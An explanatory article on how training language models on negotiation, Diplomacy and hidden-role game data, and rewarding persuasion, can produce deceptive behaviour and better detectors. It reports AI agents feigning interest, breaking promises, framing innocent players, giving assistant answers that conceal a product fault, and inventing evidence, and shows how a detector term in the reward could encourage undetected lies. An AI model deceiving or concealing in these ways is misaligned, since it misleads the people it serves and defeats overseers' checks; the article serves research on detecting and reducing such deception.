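# Training AI on persuasion, bluffing and deception data: risks of manipulation, gains in detection, and safeguards

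## What the data contains and why it serves two purposes

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers often train it further on narrower collections, some of which record people or other models bargaining, forming alliances, bluffing and betraying one another. These records come from online strategy games, paid experiments in which strangers divide goods or argue about a belief, and simulations in which models play each other. A model trained on them may become a better negotiator or a more convincing liar, and may also get better at noticing when someone else lies. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this property dual use, a term from biosecurity and weapons control for research in which the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

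People who build such datasets have considered both uses. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected hundreds of lies from players of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, and had the liars label them. In their conclusion, they propose tools that warn internet users of deception. They also anticipate game-playing agents that deceive as part of their strategy, and write that "our data would help train such agents".

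### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and bluffing

A negotiation over camping supplies shows how these four differ. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) paired strangers as campsite neighbours who had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player received a private ranking of the goods and scored five points for each package of the top-ranked good, four for the middle one and three for the lowest. In the paper's sample dialogue, the first camper ranks water first, then food, then firewood, and the second ranks food first, then firewood, then water. They agree that the first camper gets three packages of water and one of food (19 points), and the second gets three of firewood and two of food (22 points).

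*Persuasion* is influencing what someone believes or does, and it is honest when the speaker relies on claims it treats as true. The first camper refuses to give up all the food, saying that food keeps up the group's morale. This is honest persuasion because the camper had written much the same thing in private before the talks began.

The second camper wrote beforehand that the group does not drink water that often, but tells the other camper that water is "a little important to us too". This looks like a *bluff*, a move or message that misrepresents one's position in a game whose players expect such moves. The bluff is mild, since even the lowest-ranked package is worth points. It may still have helped, because the second camper then offers the water as a concession in return for all the firewood.

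*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to accept a false proposition that the deceiver does not itself act on as true. The second camper's remark about water is a deception if it was meant to make the other side overrate the group's need for water and it succeeded. A bluff can therefore also be a deception. The players of a game expect bluffs from one another and consent to them, which makes a bluff fair play, but it is still untrue and can still leave a player with a false belief.

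*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example through pressure, dependency or weakness. The sample dialogue contains none. A camper could manipulate a partner without saying anything false by exploiting the partner's fear of conflict until the partner gave in.

You often can't tell from a message's wording whether it is honest persuasion or deception. A camper who says that the group needs extra water for its morning runs is persuading honestly if water is its first priority, but deceiving if water is its last. A dataset meant to teach the difference must therefore include information the other party could not see, such as the camper's actual priorities.

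### Deception as a test of behaviour

Francis Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition in 2023 that makes no claims about what a machine thinks or feels. As Starace and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Both "intentionally" and "believes" have technical meanings here. S intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is S's reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. This is the case if S would have been just as content with the alternative had the outcome been going to happen anyway. The requirement excludes accidents, and also hallucination, which the survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had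 observed φ to be true and would act differently had it observed φ to be false. An experimenter can check this by changing what the agent observes and watching whether its behaviour changes.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a game small enough to work through by hand. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

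Suppose the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, but if it retreated, it would be attacked and earn 1. When the target sees a defence, its best choice is not to attack, because the signaller is strong nine times in ten. Neither side gains by changing its policy.

When the signaller is weak, the target acts as it would towards a strong opponent but would attack if it knew the truth, so it holds a false belief. The signaller defends in order to prevent that attack, since it would rather retreat and collect 3 if the target were certain to hold off anyway. Because the signaller defends whether it is weak or strong, its conduct does not depend on its being strong, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions therefore hold, even though the signaller has said nothing.

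The third condition also applies to a sender who is merely indifferent to the truth. By this test, a salesman who gives the same assurance whether or not it is correct does not believe it. We would expect the same indifference from a system that learns only from whether its messages worked.

A true statement can also satisfy the definition. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a formal account in which the speaker passes on evidence they believe, expecting the listener to draw a conclusion from it that the speaker does not hold. The second camper truthfully opens by asking for firewood because the group likes bigger fires. If the camper chose this opening so that the other side would think firewood was the top priority and bid less for the food, the true sentence would be deceptive. Keeping quiet about the food could deceive in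 the same way. The formal definitions in that review cover "telling or not telling", and *AI Deception* also counts strategic silence.

Starace and colleagues report that in a text-based role-playing game they designed, 95.8% of a deceptive character's successes relied on misdirection rather than fabrication. The targets were other language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily people are deceived. But a dataset that marks only false sentences would probably miss most of the deception by such a system.

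### The main kinds of data

The most closely studied records come from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War and submit their orders simultaneously. The larger force wins each battle, with no dice involved. A single player seldom has enough units, so an attack usually needs another player's support. Players negotiate for that support in private messages, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

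Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, collected 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. They could not see what the players intended, so they inferred relationships from the moves. Supporting another player's unit counts as a friendly act, and invading that player's territory or backing an enemy counts as hostile. A friendship needs at least two consecutive, reciprocated friendly acts over at least three seasons of game time, and a betrayal is a friendship that ends in at least two hostile acts. The team matched every betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. The public version, described in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), contains 250 betrayals and 250 matched friendships. To protect the players, it includes no readable conversation, only word counts, scores for politeness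 and sentiment, and lists of words in random order for each message. Someone could use this data to train a model to detect coming betrayals, but hardly to train one to write deceptive messages.

Peskov and colleagues also asked players what they intended. They ran twelve games, with 17,289 messages in total, through a chat program that held each message until its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The receiver then marked whether it seemed to be a lie. The nine games set aside for training models contain 13,132 messages. Senders marked 591 of these as lies (4.5%), and receivers suspected 566, often different ones. The two labels give four cases: a truth the receiver believes, a truth the receiver doubts, a lie the receiver catches and a lie that succeeds. Only the last comes close to Ward's definition, because a lie the receiver catches doesn't create a false belief.

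These labels have limits. Players had to label each whole message, however long, as either truth or lie, and were told to count a message that mixed the two as a lie. The instructions defined lying as saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive. The researchers also regard strategic omission as deception, but the labels can't record it when a player sends no message.

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Mafia are easier to label. A secret minority must mislead an uninformed majority, so a game's transcript and list of roles show who had reason to deceive. Peskov and colleagues object that these labels are coarse because they treat one player as always lying and another as always honest. Members of the hidden side say many true things, so a detector trained on role labels may learn to recognise roles instead of lies.

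Negotiation records usually have no labels for lies. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected human dialogues for *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) about dividing books, balls and hats, in which neither side could see how much the other valued the items. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) puts the dataset at 5,805 dialogues on 2,236 scenarios, while *AgreeMate* (2024) puts it at more than 12,000. Counting each dialogue once per participant would give only 11,610. *AgreeMate* also uses more than 6,000 dialogues between buyers and sellers of goods from Craigslist, with a label for what each utterance does, such as proposing, countering or agreeing.

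The campsite collection is smaller but more detailed. Chawla and colleagues collected 1,030 dialogues from 846 people and recorded each player's private ranking of the goods, prepared reasons, score, satisfaction and liking for the opponent. For 396 dialogues, three annotators also marked nine strategies, including small talk, appeals to fairness and playing down the partner's needs. Lying is not one of the nine, but a researcher could still find many of the misrepresentations by comparing what players said with their rankings, as with the remark about water above. In donation dialogues, such as those in the *Persuasion for Good* collection, one participant tries to talk another into giving to charity, so the outcome is an action instead of a score.

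Logs of models playing each other cost little to produce, and they can be more complete than any record of human play because the experimenter can store every player's secret role and instructions. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers treat that text as evidence of what the model believes and intends. *AI Deception* cautions that it is uncertain whether such reasoning reflects genuine intention.

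Finally, companies commission such data. Turing's *Building 2,000+ Human-Grounded Theory-of-Mind Dialogues for Persuasion Research*, a vendor's page about its own product, describes more than 2,000 human-written dialogues produced for an unnamed client. One participant defends a genuine belief while the other tries to shift it over at least 15 turns. The believer rates the belief from 0 to 100 before and after, which measures the shift directly. At intervals, both participants privately write down what they think, feel and want, and what they suppose the other thinks, feels and wants. No outside party has checked the quality of the work. The page is evidence that someone is paying for records of private belief during persuasion, but it does not show what the buyer's model went on to do.

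### Two ways of training on it

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies. Each example pairs a context *x*, such as the conversation so far, with a reply *y* that the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to each token of that reply (a token is a word or part of one). In symbols, it minimises −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍earlier₎), where *y*ₜ is the next token and *y*₍earlier₎ the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula refers to truth, so whoever selects the examples determines whether the model learns to write lies or frank replies in similar contexts. *AgreeMate* used Deal or No Deal in this way to fit models to specialised negotiating roles.

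In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own messages instead of being given a reply to imitate. When the conversation or game ends, the model receives a score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely, so that the model's average reward rises. Reinforcement learning is often combined with imitation. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, for example, uses imitation to train a simulated partner that a negotiating model can practise against. The reward in such games is usually the value of the deal. This reward is outcome-only, so a bluff that gains two points earns as much as an honest argument that gains two. Chawla and colleagues also remark that reinforcement learning on negotiation has often led to degenerate behaviour.

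### One message, three uses

The appendix to *It Takes Two to Lie* prints a long correspondence between Italy, an expert player, and Germany, who is playing for the first time. At message 233, Germany asks Italy to use its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to support a move from Spain to Gascony. Italy answers, "Consider it done." Italy marks this answer as a lie, but Germany marks it as truthful. After the turn, Germany asks why Italy moved into the North Atlantic, and Italy replies that it took a gamble that paid off. The record has no separate field for Italy's hidden intention, but the lie label shows that Italy had one, and the later exchange suggests that it had another use in mind for the fleet.

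The table shows how a developer could turn this record into an example for a deceiver, an example for a detector, and a reward.

| Field | In this record | Training a deceiver by imitation | Training a detector | Computing a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | Germany's request and the 233 messages up to it | Input | Input | The situation in which the model writes its own reply |
| Message | "Consider it done." | The reply to imitate | Input | Not needed |
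| Sender's label | Lie | Picks out lies to imitate | The correct answer | Needed if lies are to cost or earn something |
| Receiver's label | Believed | Picks out lies that worked | Not needed, though it shows how a human judged | The score, if belief earns the reward |
| Later moves and result | An unexpected move; in the end a five-way draw | Can pick out lies that paid | Withheld, since a warning must come before the move | The score, if winning earns the reward |

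A model trained to deceive and a model trained to detect deception learn from nearly the same fields. The deceiver learns to write the messages, and the lie labels only help to choose its training examples. The detector takes a message as input and learns to predict its label. Imitation does not strictly need the labels, because a model that copied all of Italy's messages would copy the lies too. The labels let a developer increase the share of lies in the training data or leave them out.

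A reward needs more than the stored record, because the model will write new messages that no human receiver has judged. A developer could train a second model on the receivers' labels to stand in for Germany, then reward the first model whenever the stand-in labels a lie as truthful. The study paid its human players in a similar way. They earned at least $40 for finishing a game, with bonuses of $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most successful lies. A reward based only on the game's result would look more innocent, but it would still credit "Consider it done." along with everything else Italy did to reach a share of the draw.

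The detector's output can also be part of the reward. Let *w* be the result of the game, *d* the detector's estimate of how likely a message is to be a lie, and *r* = *w* − λ*d* the reward. If λ is positive, lies that the detector notices reduce the reward, but lies that it misses do not. If λ is negative, the lies it notices increase the reward. The detector is therefore dual-use, because a developer can use it to discourage or encourage these lies by changing only λ.

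### What several turns add

On its own, "Consider it done" reads like a message from a loyal ally. Peskov and colleagues describe a similar case in which France told Austria that it feared an alliance between Russia and Turkey. A model given only this message classified it as truthful, while a model also given the preceding question, which asked whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating, identified the lie.

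Longer histories show how a deceiver gains trust. In the printed correspondence, Italy marks nothing as a lie before message 132. Until then, Germany confides that this is a first game, and Italy gives tactical advice, warns of other players' plans and offers to support Munich, a German city under threat. Italy then marks about fifty messages as lies, and Germany flags only one of them, which begins "I give you my word". Several of the lies draw on the earlier help. When Germany voices suspicion, Italy lists what it has done for Germany and claims to be hurt. It is impossible to tell whether Italy planned this from the start. The early messages are labelled truthful, and the goodwill in them may have been real even if Italy later exploited it.

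In the larger collection, Niculae and colleagues found that a friendship of two seasons ended with a probability of 35%, against 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Averaged over a whole friendship, the eventual betrayer writes more positively than the victim and plans less. As the break approaches, the betrayer becomes even more positive but less polite, while the victim becomes more polite and makes more requests. A detector can pick up such changes only if it has messages from several seasons, each labelled with its sender.

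Ward's definition fits a single bluff better than it fits this material. *AI Deception* makes the point that functional definitions in general suit single acts better than deception that continues and adapts to what the other side believes. Most of what made "Consider it done." credible was true when Italy wrote it, so a developer who deleted every message marked as a lie would still leave those true statements in the training data.

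## Training on games of hidden roles, negotiation and betrayal

A model can learn to deceive even from mostly honest examples if its training also rewards winning. In an early case from 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents on 5,808 Deal or No Deal dialogues, in which people negotiated over books, hats and balls. The researchers described these people as "generally honest", but some of the agents feigned interest in items that were worthless to them and later gave those items up as if making a concession.

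### Feigned interest in Deal or No Deal

Each negotiation covers five to seven items, and each party's private values for them add up to ten points. Every item is worth something to at least one party, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the human dialogues. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then let it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself and used reinforcement learning to raise its score. When both sides learned, the messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

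The team also had some agents plan before each turn by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest average score. This makes deception more likely, because a model that imitates mostly honest people would rarely send a deceptive message, but the planner will send one if it scores highest among its drafts.

In one dialogue, an agent that used both methods negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth five points to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including the books. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored ten points, the most it could, and the person scored six.

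Nothing the agent wrote was false, but Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team reports numerous such cases but no count, and an agent might open with a high demand without regard to what the other side will believe. An experimenter could test this by letting the agent practise with partners who know its values. If it stopped asking for the books, the request had probably served to mislead.

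The tactics also worked less well on people than on the practice partner. Against the imitation model, the agent that used both methods averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2, and 94% of negotiations ended in a deal. Against people, only 57% of negotiations did, because many people walked away from an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. When they reached a deal, the agent averaged 8.0 points and its human partners 7.1. But with failed negotiations counted as zero, the agent averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the 4.7 of the agent trained only by imitation.

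### Cicero's plans and promises

Cicero, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, separates the choice of moves from the writing of messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Meta trained Cicero's language model on messages from webDiplomacy.net, an online platform from which it had obtained more than 40,000 games. Brown, Dinan and colleagues acknowledge in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that such messages may include personal information and private conversations.

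During a game, Cicero infers from the conversation what the other players believe and intend, and a planning component chooses moves. The language model then receives the planned moves, such as a French army's move from Burgundy to Marseilles, and writes messages to match. Filters discard drafts that make no sense, don't fit the plan or would damage Cicero's position. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

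Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest towards the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 article in *Patterns*, citing a game in which Cicero promised to protect one player after arranging with another to attack the first. Cicero writes its messages from its planned moves, which makes it more likely to do what it says. But it can still withhold part of the plan, or abandon the plan when a better move appears.

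*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its commitments. The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people, who knew a machine was taking part, and Cicero filled the other seats. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered their planned moves and the researchers logged Cicero's. A program then extracted promised and suggested moves from the messages. A commitment counted as broken if a player promised a move and then didn't order it. Persuasion counted as successful if a player ordered a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

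| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero therefore broke fewer commitments than people did and was about half as persuasive, but it still won 20 of the 24 games. It probably won through its choice of moves. In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play each other and let only three of them communicate. Playing as France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2, an estimate uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

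These figures are evidence against the idea that Cicero became a master manipulator by learning from thousands of human betrayals, but they don't show that it was honest. Only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real, and the program could not detect a false offer of alliance that named no particular move. A player can also keep many small promises and break one that decides the game, as Park and colleagues' example suggests.

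The players' impressions are a poor guide to Cicero's honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they knew they were facing a machine, and they were bad at spotting lies. Receivers caught five of the 45 messages between people that the senders had marked as lies.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to it (273) as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to people. Training data from games between people and machines is therefore likely to contain a larger share of lies than data from games between people.

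### How a win becomes credit for every turn

Cicero relied on a separate planner. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single language model to play hidden-role games, using each game's rules to determine who had won. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters.

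The training used three games. In Werewolves, two werewolves who know each other's identity kill a player each night, and four villagers try to vote the werewolves out by day. One of the villagers, the Seer, can secretly check one player's role each night. In Undercover, four players share a secret word while two others hold a related one, and everyone describes their word without naming it. In Insider, one player already knows the word that the group is trying to guess and must avoid being identified afterwards.

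Training began with imitation of three stronger models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. These played 486 games in total, and He and colleagues used their turns from the 292 games the models won as training examples, including any lies in those turns.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B controlled one player. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The researchers dealt out roles for a game, let the model play that same deal eight times, and compared the results. This method is called group relative policy optimisation. It turns the reward *r*ᵢ of playthrough *i* into a standardised score, the advantage *A*ᵢ:

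*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the model wins two of the eight playthroughs. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each win receives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each loss receives −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Scoring losses as −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages. If the model won or lost all eight playthroughs, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that deal.

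Training applies the advantage to every turn the model took in that playthrough. Suppose it played a werewolf in one of the two won games, where it falsely accused a villager, correctly recalled an earlier vote and made a pointless remark. All three turns receive +1.73, so all three become more likely. If it had said the same things in a lost game, all three would have received −0.58. As with any outcome-only reward, the values don't depend on whether the model was honest.

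Over many playthroughs, though, the method distinguishes useful lies from useless ones. If the same lie appears in both won games and one lost game, its advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88. If it appears in one won game and three lost games, they add up to zero, because games with the lie were won at the average rate. A lie therefore becomes more likely only if games containing it are won more often than average. Imitating winning turns has no such correction, because the training data excludes the lost games in which the same lie failed.

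The training also penalizes the model for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, which slows these changes. When He and colleagues let one model play both sides, training collapsed at around 90 updates, and the model's messages ran on until they hit the length limit. This resembles the drift Lewis and colleagues saw when both of their negotiators learned.

### Fewer false statements, more false accusations

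He and colleagues tested the model on 720 fixed deals against Gemma-3-27B. Half came from the three training games, and half from Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, three hidden-role games absent from training. They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the model's public speeches, giving it every player's secret role but not the stage of training or the result of the game. The table includes the outcome of AI-LieDar, a separate test in which the model acts as an assistant with a reason to conceal bad news.

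| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, trained games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| Games won, held-out games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Hidden side: speeches accusing a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden side: speeches stating a known falsehood about the game | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
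| AI-LieDar: outright falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| AI-LieDar: partial lies | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| AI-LieDar: truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

The improvement on the training games is well supported. A second run won 81.4% of them, and ten runs with less data per update averaged 75%. The improvement on the held-out games is less certain, because He and colleagues chose the checkpoint at 180 updates partly for its performance on those games. After the same number of updates, the second run won only 38.1% of them, slightly less than the model won before reinforcement learning. The ten smaller runs, evaluated at a fixed point in training, averaged 45.8%. The typical gain from reinforcement learning on held-out games is therefore closer to six percentage points than to the main run's fifteen.

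Players on the hidden side made fewer false statements about the game and more often accused someone they knew to be innocent, which He and colleagues call framing. A false claim about how someone voted is risky because the other players can check it, whereas they can't check a claim that someone seems suspicious.

A game of Chameleon shows how little a player needs to say to do this. Every player except the Chameleon knows which word on a card is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the Chameleon must blend in. In one game, the clues included "wool", "fiber" and "soft", but an innocent player named Laura said "south". The model, playing the Chameleon, had repeated "wool" from an earlier player. It then repeated another player's argument that Laura's clue was an outlier and accused her of being the Chameleon. The group voted Laura out, and the model won. Laura's clue was odd,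 but the accusation was deceptive because the Chameleon always knows that everyone else is innocent.

He and colleagues excluded Undercover when they measured the fall in known falsehoods, because the hidden players in that game often copy other players' descriptions and present them as descriptions of their own word. After 180 updates, half of the hidden side's speeches in Undercover did this. The same training may well encourage falsehoods in games where they are hard to check.

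The labels seem reliable enough to show the broad trend. He and his colleagues read 40 of them, chosen at random, and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies. But no independent person rated the speeches, and 16 is a small sample.

On the majority side, the model learned to coordinate. After 180 updates, the share of its votes that went to an actual member of the hidden side rose from 63% to 82% in the games it trained on and from 47% to 64% in the held-out games. Seers also more often reported what they had found. Sometimes the coordination was only copying. In one game of Werewolves, the Seer complained that two players were pushing to make Shirley a target. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this almost word for word, with Shirley referring to herself by name, but they still voted out a werewolf.

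He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played against in training. The table shows each side's win rate across all six games.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side, training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, unseen opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
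| Hidden side, unseen opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the majority side about equally against both opponents. It helped the hidden side only against the opponent from training, which suggests that the model had learned to exploit patterns in Gemma's play rather than to deceive in general. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators had the same problem when they negotiated with people. Imitation, however, did improve the hidden side's results against the unseen opponent, from 26.7% to 37.5%. Examples from three different winning models may have taught it something more general than practice against a single opponent did.

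Longer training made the deception even more fragile. Between 180 and 240 updates, the model kept improving on the trained games but got worse on the held-out ones, mostly those with hidden roles. As a spy in Resistance, where a small team of saboteurs tries to make missions fail, it went from 52 wins in 60 games to 27. It had begun to play cards that helped the missions succeed.

These results all come from games between models. He and colleagues trained against one opponent and had no human players, so we can't tell from their results whether people would fall for the learned accusations. Training against a wider range of opponents might produce deception that works more broadly, and they suggest it may be necessary for that.

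### Carry-over to an assistant's answers

AI-LieDar is the closest that He and colleagues come to testing the model outside games. In each of 290 dialogues, the model plays an assistant with an incentive to hide something negative, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, plays the person asking and judges whether the assistant told the truth, lied partially by concealing or equivocating, or lied outright.

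Imitation made the assistant more truthful. The untrained model sometimes said confidently that there were no known issues, whereas the imitation-trained one more often mentioned the faulty zipper. Reinforcement learning then reduced outright falsification further, from 47% to 31% after 240 updates, but it did not produce more truthful answers, as partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The assistant made fewer statements that a customer could later prove false and gave more answers that left out or blurred the problem.

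Something similar happened on the hidden side of the games, where unverifiable accusations replaced checkable falsehoods. The experiment can't establish that the model learned a general preference for deception that is hard to refute, because He and colleagues did not train a comparison model on games without hidden roles. Other changes may have contributed. After imitation, for instance, the model's replies were about half as long as before, which leaves less room for false claims. The judge was also a model, and He and colleagues caution that their figures are comparable only with each other.

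Starace and colleagues make a stronger claim, that deceptive techniques used in games are "directly transferable" to disinformation campaigns and financial fraud. In a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms, they found that systems built for games often exploit trust and manipulate beliefs in much the same way as those campaigns and frauds. This similarity in methods is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how a trained model behaves elsewhere. In He and colleagues' test, the trained model deceived differently from the untrained one, but not more often. Experiments on whether narrow training can make a model dishonest in general use other kinds of data.

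### What wins and losses fail to teach

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from rewarding victory. The researchers trained a model in six hidden-role games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the model's average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, the average reward hardly changed. In Avalon, where a hidden team tries to sabotage missions, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that wins and losses alone don't reliably teach a model to play such games well.

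They say this is because a single result has too many causes. A player may reason well and lose because a teammate votes badly, or make a foolish accusation and win anyway. Since every turn gets the same credit, the model needs many games before the useful turns stand out.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained a model to play only one role in Avalon, the clearest improvement came with the Assassin. The Assassin belongs to the hidden team and can win at the end by identifying Merlin, an opposing player with secret knowledge, so much of its success depends on one decision. The trained model wrote shorter and shorter messages during the game, often just agreeing with others, and concentrated on the final guess. Outcome-only reward can evidently work well when the outcome depends on a single choice.

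He and colleagues nevertheless made it work in longer games. They first trained the model by imitation, which raised its win rate on trained games from 33% to 57%, while Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage. A higher starting win rate matters because the model learns nothing from a group of identical results. A model that wins 10% of its games will lose all eight playthroughs of a deal 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), whereas one that wins half will get eight identical results on fewer than 1% of deals. The two teams also used different models, opponents and measurements, and neither tested which difference explained the outcome.

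Other researchers have changed what receives the credit. Work by He and colleagues mentions several such methods for Werewolf. In 2024, Zelai Xu and colleagues had a language model propose actions and trained a separate component to choose among them. Their later method, latent space policy optimisation, alternates between two steps. The first groups possible messages into a limited number of strategies and uses game theory to work out how often to play each. The second uses preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour some replies over others, to make the language model's messages follow those frequencies. Rong Ye and colleagues instead collect responses from games between several models and train on judgements of each response.

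These methods could make learned deception easier to inspect. A developer with a list of strategies can see whether training favours, say, a werewolf's false claim to be the Seer. If the only reward is for winning, the developer has to look for such habits in the transcripts afterwards, as He and colleagues did. But a list of strategies does not by itself discourage deception, because training will still favour the false claim if it wins more games.

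Zhang and colleagues' solution was to reward two skills directly. The first is *social reading*, or working out the hidden roles, and the model earns more the closer its guesses are to the truth. The second is *social influence*, or changing what others do, and the model earns more if the other players' votes move in the direction it intended. The combined reward also credits useful events such as voting out an opponent, and subtracts penalties for invalid output and for revealing information that the rules require players to keep secret.

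With this reward, the win rate of a model that controlled the whole majority side in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to more than 90%. The model also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine models it had not trained against. As in He and colleagues' experiment, skill on the majority side carried over to new opponents. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same test for the hidden side.

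They also had evaluators compare complete games without knowing which model had played. The average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 on a five-point scale, while the rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00. The paper describes the evaluators as invited people but also refers to an "evaluator model family", so some of the ratings may have come from a model.

The influence reward is the more worrying part of this method. It rewards players on the majority side for persuading others to vote against a werewolf, and it rewards werewolves when villagers suspect one another or spare a werewolf. In a separate experiment on One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained five models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. The Minion chose an innocent target and was rewarded for drawing the other players' votes to that target.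 The share of votes against the target increased for all five models, by between 2.1% and 28.7%.

The model in He and colleagues' study learned to frame innocent players because this tended to accompany victory. Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded their Minion for the framing itself. They warn that rewarding persuasion can make a model more influential without making the resulting beliefs any truer.

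## Training a model to change a listener's beliefs

Zhang and colleagues rewarded their Minion for the votes it drew to an innocent player. A developer can also reward a model for changing the belief behind a vote. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this in a mock courtroom with a complete list of the genuine evidence, so they could count the facts the model made up. After training, the model invented more than six facts per trial, up from about one.

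### The prosecutor and the juror

The experiment has a sender, which tries to persuade, and a receiver, whose belief the researchers measure. Let μ₀ be the probability that the receiver gives to the sender's claim at the start, and μ₃ the probability after the sender's third message. The reward is

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r*_f

where *r*_f is a small score for laying out the reasoning and the argument in the required format. If the receiver moves from 0.1 to 0.8, the sender earns 0.7 plus the format term. Wei and colleagues used the same training method as He and colleagues, which compares several attempts at one case. All of those attempts start from the same μ₀, so subtracting it doesn't affect which attempt comes out ahead. In effect, training favours whatever leaves the receiver most convinced.

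The 1,221 cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each has a short background and a fixed list of evidence, and Wei and colleagues kept 100 cases for testing. The sender, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror, who sees only the background and what the prosecutor says. The prosecutor makes three arguments of about 500 words each, and after each one the juror replies and states a probability of guilt. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and has instructions to change its estimate only for compelling, specific and well-supported proof.

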